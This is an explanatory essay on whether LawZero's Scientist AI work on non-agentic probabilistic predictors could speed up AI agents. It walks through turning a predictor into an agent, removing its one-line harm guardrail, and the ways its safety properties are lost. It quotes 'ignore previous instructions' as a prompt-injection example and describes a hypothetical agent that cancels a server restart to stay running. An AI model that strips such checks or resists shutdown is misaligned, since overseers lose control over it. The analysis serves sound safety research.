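# Does research on non-agentic probabilistic world models speed up the development of AI agents?

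## What is the worry, and what must be true for it to hold?

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an AI system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and 2018 Turing Award winner, published the design with colleagues in February 2025, and LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit whose research he directs, is trying to build it. They mean it as a safer alternative to AI agents, on which the leading companies increasingly focus. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about particular outcomes, such as a program that is told to book a trip and then searches, compares and pays on its own. Bengio fears that agents with more than human ability could escape human control. He argues that a system built only to explain and predict would bring many of the same benefits with far less of that danger.

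The worry is that research on non-agentic world models could strengthen the agents it is meant to displace. Agents also need to predict, because choosing well between actions requires knowing what each would lead to. If researchers working on safe predictors find better ways to predict, companies that build agents could use those methods without the safety constraints, and stronger agents would arrive sooner.

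### Predicting and acting

When a weather service puts the chance of rain tonight at 30%, it is making a prediction, whose accuracy does not depend on whether anyone wants rain. An automatic sprinkler that switches itself on or off based on that forecast to keep a lawn green is a very simple agent. A better forecast makes the sprinkler work better, but the sprinkler has no effect on the forecast's accuracy. The worry that research on world models will speed up the development of AI agents comes from this one-way dependence.

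*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one state of the world over another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning. By this definition, a classifier that learns to match its data has no preference, but it acquires one if its makers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. The paper lists intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of things a system can do) as the three ingredients of a dangerous agent. The Scientist AI it proposes is supposed to have no goals and very few affordances, because it can only report probabilities. It would still have the intelligence, which is very useful for building agents.

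Much of this intelligence is in a world model, a learned model of how the world behaves, including what would follow from an action. For the lawn, it would cover how fast the soil dries and how wet the grass would be at dawn if the sprinkler ran for ten minutes. A causal model is a world model in the form of a graph that links each fact to its direct causes. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, so seeing wet grass is decent evidence of rain, but wetting the grass with a hose will not bring rain. Anyone who plans to intervene needs to distinguish seeing wet grass from wetting it, and a list of correlations alone doesn't make that distinction.

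Reasoning backwards from effects to causes takes a lot of computation when there are many possible causes. Suppose that it rains on 30% of nights, that the sprinkler runs on 20% of nights regardless of the weather, and that the grass is wet in the morning whenever either has happened. The grass is then wet on 44% of mornings, and the probability that it rained, given wet grass, is 0.30 divided by 0.44, or about 68%. This is called a posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. With two possible causes, there are only four combinations to add up, but with thirty yes-or-no causes there are more than a billion, and most real questions involve far more than thirty. Amortized inference avoids this sum by training a neural network once, on a great many simulated cases, so that it can give quick approximate answers to new questions.

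Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Bengio and colleagues illustrate miscalibration with football. A pundit guarding his reputation hedges more than he needs to, while someone who knows nothing about the game feels certain that the team with the star player will win. They also warn that calibration alone does not make a system honest, because a network can be perfectly calibrated about what people would *say* and still repeat their lies and mistakes when asked what is true.

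### The design of Scientist AI

The 2025 version has two parts. A world model proposes causal theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight, its posterior, which is proportional to two things multiplied together: how simple the theory is and how well it predicts the data. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer, and returns the average of what all the theories imply:

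P(answer given question and data) = sum over theories of P(answer given question and theory) × P(theory given data)

The averaging is meant to make the system safer. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one implies a 90% chance that some action causes harm while the other implies none. Ordinary training can settle on either theory and become confident in it. The average is 45%, which would lead a cautious user not to take the action. Nobody can list all the theories, so the design relies on neural networks to sample them. One candidate is the GFlowNet, a network trained to sample objects with probability proportional to a reward, which here is a theory's simplicity times its fit to the evidence. It is trained to cover all the good theories, whereas a learner that only maximizes reward may settle on one.

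If the theories are separated from the answering, a learned world model could generate practice questions for the inference machine, which should then need much less real data. The 2025 paper compares this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing it well takes a large network. The rules can generate unlimited practice games, and AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games of that kind. The claim that a world model can reduce the need for real data is about capability as much as safety, and an agent builder could find it attractive. It was also untested at scale. Bengio and colleagues conceded that researchers had tried these inference methods only on narrow domains with comparatively small networks, and that model-based systems had generally done less well where the world model has to be learned.

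By July 2026 the design had changed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that begins with the training data. Most text enters as a record that somebody made a claim, with details such as who made it and when. A separate syntax marks statements about the world itself, such as direct measurements, proven theorems and hypotheses. The paper calls this contextualization. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast, Bengio gave the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. The system has to explain why they say it, which includes estimating the probability that the Earth is flat. Given everything else in the data, a shared false belief explains their statements better than a flat Earth does.

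The main component of the 2026 design is the Predictor, a network that assigns probabilities to statements. It can answer a question directly or use an Explainer, a second learned component that proposes intermediate statements, much as a mathematician sketches a proof. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements too, and averages over several sets of them. The Explainer is a form of amortized inference, because it has learned in advance which hypotheses are worth considering for a given question.

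The Predictor sits inside a scaffold, ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its answers. The scaffold includes a guardrail that blocks an action or answer when its predicted probability of harm is too high. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer when the first exceeds the second by at least a set threshold. For example, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7.

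The safety case rests on consequence invariance, which means that the training process never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world. An election forecaster paid for being right could gain by publishing forecasts that sway the vote. The Predictor has no such incentive, because training scores it only against a fixed dataset. Events after deployment can enter a later dataset as ordinary records, but they are never used to score the current Predictor. From this and further assumptions, Bengio and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of training a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar error score, and the most that training could multiply that share. The inequality follows quickly from the assumptions, so the safety case depends mainly on the argument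 that both numbers are small. That argument is still based on plausibility, not measurement. The result does not cover human misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

Much of this still exists only as a specification. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization without giving a finished algorithm, and in April Bengio was still describing a first rough prototype as something planned. For now, agent builders could borrow mostly ideas, training objectives and proofs.

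LawZero's aims explain why it wants the system at all. LawZero (2026) describes its mission as safe-by-design AI that can accelerate scientific discovery, provide oversight for agents and advance the understanding of AI risks. The 2025 paper gives the system three uses:

- As a research tool, it would propose theories and then suggest the experiments most likely to tell them apart, which people would carry out or simulate.
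- As a guardrail, it would estimate the harm that another AI's proposed action might do, and block the action if the estimate is too high.
- As an aid to building safer advanced AI, it would help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible at all, and if so how to make one.

Only the research tool could be used in a world without agents. The guardrail exists to make agents safer to deploy, and the last use might result in an agent.

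### What critics have argued so far

Little seems to have been published about the acceleration worry. A limited search found nobody who makes or rebuts the argument for Scientist AI in print, though it could easily have missed something. Critics have argued instead about whether the system would stay non-agentic. At an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), an audience member asked whether someone could fine-tune or prompt the system into an agent. Bengio accepts that people could turn it into one on purpose, and LawZero is now working on an agentic version of its own. He also told another listener that "we're not going to be able to" convince the top labs not to develop agents.

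The longest exchange is in the comments under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the forum post that announced the 2025 paper. One commenter thought the line between agents and predictors was too sharp. The commenter wrote that it is easy to train a network to sort chess moves by quality, and that the network is an agent only because somebody labels its outputs "moves". Another replied that the training signal matters more than the label. In the second commenter's view, a system trained on a company's share price over many years is almost certain to become a powerful agent, while a system scored only on its own outputs is much less likely to.

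Another comment in the thread bears more directly on speed. Its writer guessed that a less agentic system would probably need more computing power to reach a given level of ability, because agency is useful, and called for experiments. If the guess is right, it weakens the acceleration worry, because agent builders would gain little by borrowing from a method that does less with the same resources.

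On the forum LessWrong, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the consequences of the proposal's success have not been thought through. In its example, a user asks how to cure cancer, and the answer is a series of steps that could include building an agent to do it. This is a different concern from the acceleration worry. Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, lists other objections in his summary of it: the world wants agents, critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as on paper, and it may arrive too late to matter. The last objection, if correct, weakens the acceleration worry about the finished system, because people building agents would have little to learn from a predictor that trails the best agents. Papers published along the way could still reach them early.

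Bengio himself gives the worry some support. In the abstract of *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he attributes the rapid rise of agents partly to scientific advances that brought "system 2 cognition", meaning slow step-by-step reasoning, into neural networks. The 2026 paper describes its Explainer in the same terms. So in his account, methods of this general type have already made agents better. His remark also suggests that agent builders had such methods before LawZero published its version, which makes it harder to blame LawZero for the next improvement.

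### The five premises

The worry is easier to test when written out as an argument. The argument below is a reconstruction, and none of the critics above puts it this way.

1. People can convert a non-agentic predictor into an agent, either whole or by reusing its parts.
2. The converted system, or the parts, would improve on what agent builders already have.
3. Agent builders would adopt them.
4. Without the safety program, agent builders would not have had the same improvement as soon.
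5. The safety that the program adds does not make up for the speed-up.

If the first four claims are true, the program speeds up the development of agents. The fifth claim is that this is bad on balance. The full worry holds only if all five are true, and any one of them could be false even if the other four are true.

Conversion could fail if a predictor trained this way answered questions well but was useless for choosing actions. Improvement requires more, since a converted predictor might work and still be worse than the agents that companies already sell. Adoption could fail even if the methods were better, because they might cost too much to run or fit badly with the way companies train their models. Premise 4 concerns the program's counterfactual contribution, which is what it finds that others would not have found, and how much sooner it finds the rest. If three other groups would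 have published the same technique within the year, the program sped things up by a few months at most. If the program hastened agents by six months but also produced a guardrail that made them much safer, the worry would be mistaken even though the first four premises were true.

If someone assigned each premise a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 17%. We should be wary of that figure, because splitting any claim into enough premises makes it look unlikely. The premises also depend on one another. Companies would hurry to adopt a method that makes agents much better, so strong evidence for improvement is also evidence for adoption. But other laboratories are already looking for large, visible gains, which makes premise 4 less likely for such a method. LawZero should worry most about a method that helps agents a good deal and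 that hardly anyone else was pursuing.

LawZero's own plan will work only if something close to the first three premises comes true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most companies would adopt a technique that gave them both safety and capability, and he hopes to offer them an agent with the same guarantees as the Predictor. LawZero says its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If a company adopts the whole package, the program succeeds through conversion and adoption. But a company could take only the Explainer, or only the method for learning causal theories, and then train the result by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the outcomes it achieves. The 2026 paper rules out that kind of training for its own Predictor, but LawZero cannot prevent other developers from using it.

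## How does a system that only predicts become one that acts?

The sprinkler in the weather example is an agent because somebody wrote a rule that connects a forecast to a tap. According to Premise 1, people can do the same with a non-agentic predictor. The Predictor in Scientist AI is meant to answer questions about almost anything, including what would follow from an action, so a similar rule would turn it into a much more general agent. The rule is short, and Bengio and his co-authors describe versions of it themselves.

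### The basic loop

Suppose an online shop goes down because its server has run out of disk space. The goal is to get the shop running again within an hour, and the harm to avoid is the permanent loss of customer records. An ordinary program with access to the server could work like this:

1. List the actions available now.
2. For each action, ask the Predictor how likely the goal is if the program takes it.
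3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record of the case and start again.

Written as a formula, the program chooses the action

a* = argmax over a of P(goal | do(a), history)

Here "argmax" means the action a that makes the probability largest, and the history is everything the program has seen and done so far. The "do" marks an action that the program itself takes, rather than one that appears in the data. If engineers delete log files mainly in the worst outages, deletion will be correlated with failure in the records even if it usually helps. A program that mistook this correlation for the effect of deleting the files would avoid a good remedy.

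Say that the program has three options, with these invented probabilities:

| Action | Success | Harm | Share when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old logs | 0.9 | 0.2 | 45% |
| Move the logs to a second disk | 0.7 | 0.01 | 35% |
| E-mail the engineer on call | 0.4 | 0.001 | 20% |

With the rule alone, the program deletes the logs, which has a one-in-five chance of losing customer records. If the programmer adds a limit of 0.05 on the probability of harm, the limit rules out deletion and the program moves the logs instead. This lowers the probability of success by 20 percentage points and makes harm twenty times less likely.

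Now suppose the second disk is full too. The program adds this to the history and queries the Predictor again. The Predictor now gives moving the logs a 10% chance of success, so the program e-mails the engineer. The Predictor has not learned or stored anything between the two rounds, because it only answers each question it is given. But the system as a whole reacts to events and keeps working towards a result, which makes it an agent.

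The program's preference comes entirely from the goal the programmer sets. If the programmer replaces that goal with its opposite, keeping the shop offline, the three probabilities become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the bare rule leads the program to e-mail the engineer and wait. The Predictor's model of the world is the same in both cases. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe having a goal as an arbitrary choice between that goal and its negation, and here the programmer makes that choice outside the network.

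### Sampling instead of maximizing

The last column of the table comes from a milder version of the rule. The program assumes that the shop is running again, computes how likely each action is to have led to that, and draws an action at random from the resulting distribution, P(a | goal achieved, history). If all three actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability of drawing each one is its success probability divided by 2.0, the sum of the three success probabilities. The average chance of harm is then about 9%, compared with 20% under the bare rule.

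The starting probabilities make a large difference. If engineers in this situation e-mail a colleague 80% of the time, move the logs 15% of the time and delete them 5% of the time, the program will e-mail in about 68% of cases and delete in only 10%. The chance of harm falls to about 2%, because the program now behaves like a typical engineer who happens to succeed.

A builder who wants results can easily remove this restraint. If all actions start out equally probable, asking which one would have worked ten times in a row raises the share of deletion from 45% to 92%, so the sampler behaves almost like the bare rule. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization, even though nobody gave the system a reward.

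### One line of code

The whole agent fits in a few lines, written here in a mixture of English and the programming language Python:

```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    options = propose(history)
    options = [a for a in options if P(harm | do(a), history) < 0.05]
    best = the option a with the highest P(goal | do(a), history)
    history = history + best + result_of(best)
```

The line with "harm" in it is the entire safety check. If someone removes that line, the program still runs, and it deletes the logs. The program also succeeds more often without the line, which gives a careless builder a reason to remove it.

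### Long plans

The example is easy because it has three options and each is a single step. Ten options at each of five steps make 100,000 possible sequences. At one second per question, scoring them all would take about 28 hours, and the shop was supposed to be back within an hour. With twenty steps, there are 10^20 sequences, and a machine that scored a million per second would need about three million years.

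The program could save time by scoring only the next step, which takes 50 questions for the five-step plan. But the value of a step depends on what comes after it. A queen sacrifice in chess that wins for a grandmaster will usually lose for a beginner, so the Predictor would have to assume how well the program will play afterwards. If it assumes average play, it will underrate every move that needs a skilful follow-up.

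So a competitive agent also needs something that proposes a few good plans. Bengio and colleagues faced the same problem with scientific experiments, which are too numerous to list. In 2025 they suggested training a separate generator, a GFlowNet, that proposes experiments more often when they would reveal more about which theory is right. To estimate how much an experiment would reveal, they would draw a theory from the world model, use the Predictor's forerunner to simulate the outcome if that theory were true, and train a second network to compute the score quickly. Since an experiment is a kind of action and gaining information is a kind of goal, much the same method would produce a generator of plans if the score were changed.

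An agent company may not even need that, since it already has a model that proposes actions. Bengio and colleagues (2026) point out that a scaffold may call both an untrusted agentic model and a guardrail, and that the resulting system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. They have a harm check in mind, but a company could use the same arrangement to help its agent choose actions, by having the Predictor estimate which of the agent's proposals is most likely to succeed.

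### Why a good guardrail is close to a planner

A Predictor good enough to serve as a guardrail is probably also useful for choosing actions, because both jobs require estimating the probability of an outcome given an action. To decide whether to release an answer, the guardrail needs the probability of harm if the system releases it, P(harm | context, do(release)). Replacing "harm" with "goal" and "release" with another action gives the probability a planner needs to evaluate that action.

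Bengio and colleagues also build this ability into the training. They require the Predictor to answer questions about the effects of its own released predictions, and a meaningful share of the training questions must be about how those releases could cause harm. A Predictor that failed at such questions would fail at the first job LawZero wants it to do.

The 2025 design was somewhat harder to convert into an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system to suppose that its output has no effect on the world, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This stops a prediction from making itself come true. A planner can't work under that assumption, because it needs to know what effect its output will have. The 2026 design asks the Predictor to model those effects directly, which solves a problem with self-fulfilling forecasts but also makes the Predictor easier to convert.

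A Predictor that works well as a guardrail might still make a mediocre agent, because planning requires more precise estimates. A guardrail only has to determine whether an action crosses a limit. In the example, it would still block the deletion if its estimate of harm were off by 0.1. A planner has to rank options that are all fairly good, and small differences add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes fifty steps without an error about 61% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to about 22%.

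The Predictor can also be turned into an agent through ordinary language modelling. Bengio and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that a well-trained Predictor would keep enough information to reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. Given the start of a text, one would ask the Predictor for the probability that each possible word comes next, and these probabilities together would form the language model's prediction.

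If they are right, someone could recover a conventional language model and build an agent around it in the usual way. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that this works even without further tuning. The scaffold puts the goal in the prompt, and the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written. Such an agent would again imitate people, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

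### What Bengio and his colleagues say about conversion

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. For example, a program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then carry out the answers. They add that feeding new observations back into the system could give it situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own place in the world. Someone could create an agent by accident by building a helpful assistant that keeps notes and acts on the Predictor's suggestions.

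They propose to guard against this with another copy of Scientist AI, which would block dangerous questions and answers. They also stress that technical measures alone cannot remove the risk and that laws and treaties will be needed too.

The abstract of the 2026 paper also acknowledges that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". An appendix addresses the objection that a useful AI has to do things, such as search databases, run code and ask for more information. It answers that the scaffold or a person can act while the Predictor stays non-agentic. The scaffold may use tools to make the current prediction more accurate, and any learned component that picks the tools should have better predictions as its only measure of success.

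This rule would keep tool use within narrow limits, but the scaffold would still propose a call, score it, make it, and add the result to the next question. LawZero's non-agentic system would therefore already contain most of the loop described above, and an agent builder would mainly have to change what counts as success.

By April 2026, Bengio was saying that the plan included turning the predictor into an agent. He told Wiblin that he had put too much emphasis on non-agentic predictors in his talks, given that the world is demanding agents. Once you have an honest predictor, he said, you can ask it about actions and goals, and "you can actually just produce a policy out of it", meaning a rule for choosing actions. LawZero's next research step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI, which would reuse the Predictor and train it "in a modified way" that gives the same kind of guarantees.

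The choice of question matters, because one that sounds sensible can produce a reckless agent. Bengio's example was to ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. For the broken shop, if success and harm are independent, deleting the logs achieves both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and moving them with a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.69. A program that maximized this probability would still delete the logs, because it would treat losing the customer database as no worse than leaving the shop offline. Bengio was giving an illustration in an interview, and a separate limit on harm avoids the problem.

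The July 2026 paper covers only the Predictor and does not give the mathematics behind the agentic version. Bengio and colleagues write there that designing an agent is beyond the paper's scope, and that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that their design tries to exclude. Whether the "modified" training avoids this is probably the most important open question about the plan. Bengio probably wants a modified training method because an agent that scores long lists of options would be slow, and a network trained to propose good actions directly would be much faster.

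### Which safety properties survive

Converting a predictor into an agent would matter less if the agent stayed as safe as the predictor. Four features of the predictor's design are supposed to make it safe, and some are easier to remove than others.

**The guardrail** is the easiest to remove because it is a single condition in the scaffold. Bengio told Wiblin that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail", but only the person who runs the scaffold can do this. If LawZero offered the Predictor as an online service with the guardrail on its own servers, customers could build the loop but not remove the guardrail. If LawZero published the weights or the complete training method, anyone with enough computing power could run a version without the guardrail.

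**Statelessness** means that the Predictor's answer depends only on the current question and that it stores nothing between questions. This is meant to deprive it of the lasting memory that an agent needs to pursue a goal. A builder can get around this by keeping a log and pasting it into the next question, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 as the way someone could turn the system into an agent.

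Some of the benefit still remains, because the agent's memory is a text file that people can read, correct or erase, and they can replay any decision by asking the same question again. This is much harder with a network that carries hidden memory from one step to the next. A builder who found text files too slow could later train such a memory into the network, but would then lose this benefit too.

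**Contextualized data** is the feature that a company building agents would be most likely to keep, because it could make them easier to sell as well as safer. Agents that read web pages and e-mails are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. The Scientist AI format records a line such as "ignore previous instructions" as something a source wrote, so the system should treat it as evidence about the source and not as an order. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, though not against an attack on the software that labels the text.

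The distinction between what is true and what somebody said could wear away if the company further trained the Predictor on unlabelled text or on recordings of people at work. The distinction may also be weaker from the start in LawZero's early products. The full design calls for training from scratch, but the short-term plan of 2025 was to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which has already learned to imitate people.

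The basic loop fully preserves **consequence invariance** because it does not retrain anything. Bengio and colleagues explain the property with a number that moves one step up or down at each tick. Publishing a forecast changes the odds, so if the forecast gives "up" a 60% chance, the chance becomes 60%. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% is therefore correct, and a predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number towards +5 by forecasting "up" whenever the number is lower and "down" whenever it is higher.

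A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number towards any fixed target except zero, because any push it gives at +3 must be mirrored at −3. But when several forecasts would each come true if issued, the scaffold in the 2026 design has to choose one. It must use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If a builder's criterion is "get the number to +5", the system will steer the number there, even though the Predictor inside it is still consequence-invariant.

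The loop gives the system a goal without giving the Predictor one. Later reinforcement learning would change the Predictor itself, so it would no longer be free of goals.

A less obvious way to lose the property is to choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on what happened after deployment, which Bengio and colleagues forbid. An agent company that tested twenty versions and shipped the one that completed the most tasks would break that rule without doing any reinforcement learning, and would probably regard the choice as ordinary quality control.

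### What the 2026 proof leaves out

The safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if answering questions from behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering anything. The theorem does not apply to an agent that ranks actions and carries out the best one, because that is a different system. Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work, and they also do not cover hostile questions or interactions between several Predictors.

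Extending the proof would take more than rewording it, partly because risks accumulate. Moving the logs has a 1% chance of harm, well under the 5% limit, but an agent that takes a hundred such actions has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once, if the risks are independent. Bengio and colleagues recognize that many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable whole. Even for a system that only answers questions, they have to assume separately that the total risk stays within bounds. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers but have not worked out how, and an agent would use up such a budget quickly.

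The guardrail also works only if it is safe to give no answer. That is reasonable for a system that answers questions, since withholding an answer usually leaves things as they were. But an agent steering a car through traffic can't stop deciding. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent would need a cautious default action for such moments, and somebody would have to design it for each setting. The short program above has the same problem when no option passes the harm check and the list is empty.

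A further problem is that the theorem is about harms that need many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies each, for a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^-20000. Bengio and colleagues say that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

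This reasoning is much weaker for agents. One bad action can wipe a database, and the proof explicitly excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes. A planner also searches many options for the one that looks best, so it tends to find the places where the Predictor is too optimistic, and the errors don't need to line up by chance to cause harm.

### Would such an agent be safer than today's?

Bengio's main reason for preferring an agent built on an honest predictor is that its goal would be written in the scaffold, where anyone with access could read it. Current agents, he argues, pick up goals that nobody chose, first by imitating people and then through training that rewards them for pleasing people. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues guess that strong guarantees for a powerful agent will require limits on how the agent is built. They suggest that a Scientist AI converted into an agent,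 with its guardrails still in place, would be a good starting point.

The argument is plausible for an agent of that kind. People could see its goal and read its memory, and a component with no stake in the outcome would estimate the harm of each action. Today's agents don't have all three features.

A visible goal can still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the server is due for a restart that would interrupt the agent, and cancelling the restart raises the chance of reaching the goal from 0.90 to 0.93. An agent following the bare rule will cancel it. A program that picks the highest number will do this whenever staying switched on helps, even if it has no hidden wish to survive. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for action plans could bring back such dangers even without any reward.

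The harm check would then have to catch it, and whether it does depends on how people define harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure, meaning a determined search for loopholes, would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. That is a fair answer for a predictor that nobody is using to plan. But an agent's planner searches for actions that score well on the goal and still pass the check, which puts the definition of harm under the pressure they hoped to avoid.

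Bengio's comparison also assumes that the builder keeps the design intact. If a company took the Predictor, removed the harm check and trained the network on task results, it would have an agent with goals shaped by reward, much like the agents it sells now but possibly with a better understanding of the world. Bengio has not claimed that such an agent would be safer.

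## Do agents do better with a learned model of the world?

A predictor turned into an agent speeds up the field only if it improves on the agents companies already have (premise 2). The most obvious improvement it could offer is a better world model. Learned world models have clearly helped agents that play games and have let robots plan. Results are much more mixed for agents based on language models, the kind companies now sell. Researchers report gains from several methods, mostly with small or old models, but correct predictions added very little in two careful tests.

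### Three uses of a world model

An agent can use a world model to search ahead before it acts, as the program for the online shop did. The classic example with a learned model is MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020. Unlike its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules of its games built in, MuZero learned its own model from play and used that to search. It matched AlphaZero at Go and chess and did very well at Atari video games. But its model predicted only what the search needed, such as how good a position was and which moves looked promising, and was not the general description of the world that LawZero wants.

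Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) applies the same idea to robot arms. It was trained mostly on ordinary video, then on a small amount of robot footage. To move an object, it compares possible arm movements and picks the one whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal.

Agents can also train on experience that a learned model generates. A robot would need about two weeks without a break to complete 10,000 practice runs of two minutes each. A thousand copies of a learned model, each running at the same speed as the robot, would produce as many runs in twenty minutes. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, learns a model from its own experience and then improves its behaviour on sequences that the model generates. With a single set of settings, it beat specialized methods on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations.

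Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), is probably the closest existing parallel to the worry that research on non-agentic world models will speed up the development of agents. It learned a model of Minecraft passively, from recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model and found diamonds in the real game.

The third use is to let the agent practise in an environment generated by a model. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a world that a player can walk around in, and in 2025 the company let its game-playing agent SIMA 2 act and improve in such worlds. The agent interacts with a generated world as it would with any other game on the screen, so the model can come from a different team or company.

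An agent that searches ahead has to run the model every time it makes a decision. The other two uses require the model only during training, so a company could train an agent against a predictor like LawZero's and sell the agent without the predictor or its guardrail.

Games have clear rules and quick feedback, which most useful work lacks. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that learned models had done less well outside games because the models were not rich enough and because inference about hidden causes was too inefficient. They are trying to fix both problems in their research program. If their diagnosis is right and the program succeeds, premise 2 becomes much more likely than it looks from past results.

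### Adding a world model to a language agent

The leading agents of 2026 are language models that companies have trained further with reinforcement learning. As far as is publicly known, none of them relies on a separate explicit world model. The same network stores their knowledge of the world and chooses their next action.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this under unusually favourable conditions. They gave nine image-reading models a perfect world model, an exact copy of the environment in which the agent could try a move before making it. The tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling in, reach a target in a 3D scene, handle objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

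Six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the copy, and one did equally well. The other two improved, GPT-5 from 47% to 48% and GPT-5-mini from 41% to 43%. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in almost every episode and fell from 35% to 27%. Results dropped further when Qian and colleagues made agents simulate each action before taking it. The agents often replanned repeatedly without making progress, or used the copy only to confirm a guess they had already made.

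This result counts against trying to improve an agent by giving it a good predictor, but the evidence is limited. Qian and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini, and the models they did test are well behind today's best. Newer models may also make better use of foresight, since GPT-5, among the strongest in the test, gained 12 points on the frozen lake and 8 points on Sokoban.

The other reason is that the agents had to decide when to simulate and how to interpret the result, whereas the shop program's code fixes both in advance. An ordinary search program with an exact copy of a small Sokoban board could try sequences of moves until one worked. The experiment mainly shows that a predictor needs to be paired with a good decision procedure. LawZero's work on prediction would not supply that procedure, although agent builders could write one or train their models to consult the predictor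 properly.

Learned models, which make mistakes, have also given mixed results. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) found that two earlier methods often left agents worse off than having no world model. Its own method, WorldEvolver, looks up similar past episodes and writes new rules when a prediction fails. One test environment was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. There, one type of agent solved 26.1% of tasks without a world model and 27.6% with the full method. These percentages match 35 and 37 tasks out of 134, so the improvement may be two tasks. When the agent used the predictions without selecting among them, it solved only 24.6%.

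*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) reports a much larger gain. Its hybrid world model raised the success rate of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, from 47% to 73%. The other models in the comparison, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, ended up between 73% and 79.5%. This narrow range suggests the added model mostly corrected basic errors, such as impossible actions and false beliefs about the current state. If so, a model that rarely makes those errors would gain less.

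*World State Generator* (2026) comes closer to helping competitive agents. It describes a planning model trained on about 226,000 recorded runs in worlds where a program enforces the rules. The model writes a plan as a series of states that the program can check, and rewrites the rest of the plan when a state fails. Across seven benchmarks, this raised the success rates of two open models with about 30 billion parameters to the level of a proprietary model. But the training runs paired failures with the repairs that followed, so the planning model could learn how to recover from mistakes as well as how the world works. A pure predictor would not necessarily learn how to recover.

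These gains would help weaker models catch up. A world model would speed up the development of more powerful agents only if it also helped the strongest current ones, and none of these experiments shows that it does.

The worry is more convincing for agents that do AI research. Experiments on language models are slow and expensive, so predicting their results is valuable. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses an unchanged language model as a world model to predict the results of proposed experiments from the records of earlier ones. The system then runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their results to the records. A related method, WMRL, uses such predictions as rewards to train the research agent itself, and corrects the predictions against real runs at every training step.

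Predicting the results of experiments is also one of the main things LawZero wants Scientist AI to do. If its predictor were much better at this than an ordinary language model, people automating AI research would have an obvious use for it. Of the possible kinds of spillover through world models, this one deserves the most concern, because better research agents could speed up work on other agents too.

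### Does better prediction lead to better action?

A company could also train the agent itself to predict what will happen, without adding a separate model. Several recent methods do this, and the agents reportedly complete more tasks. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions caused the improvement.

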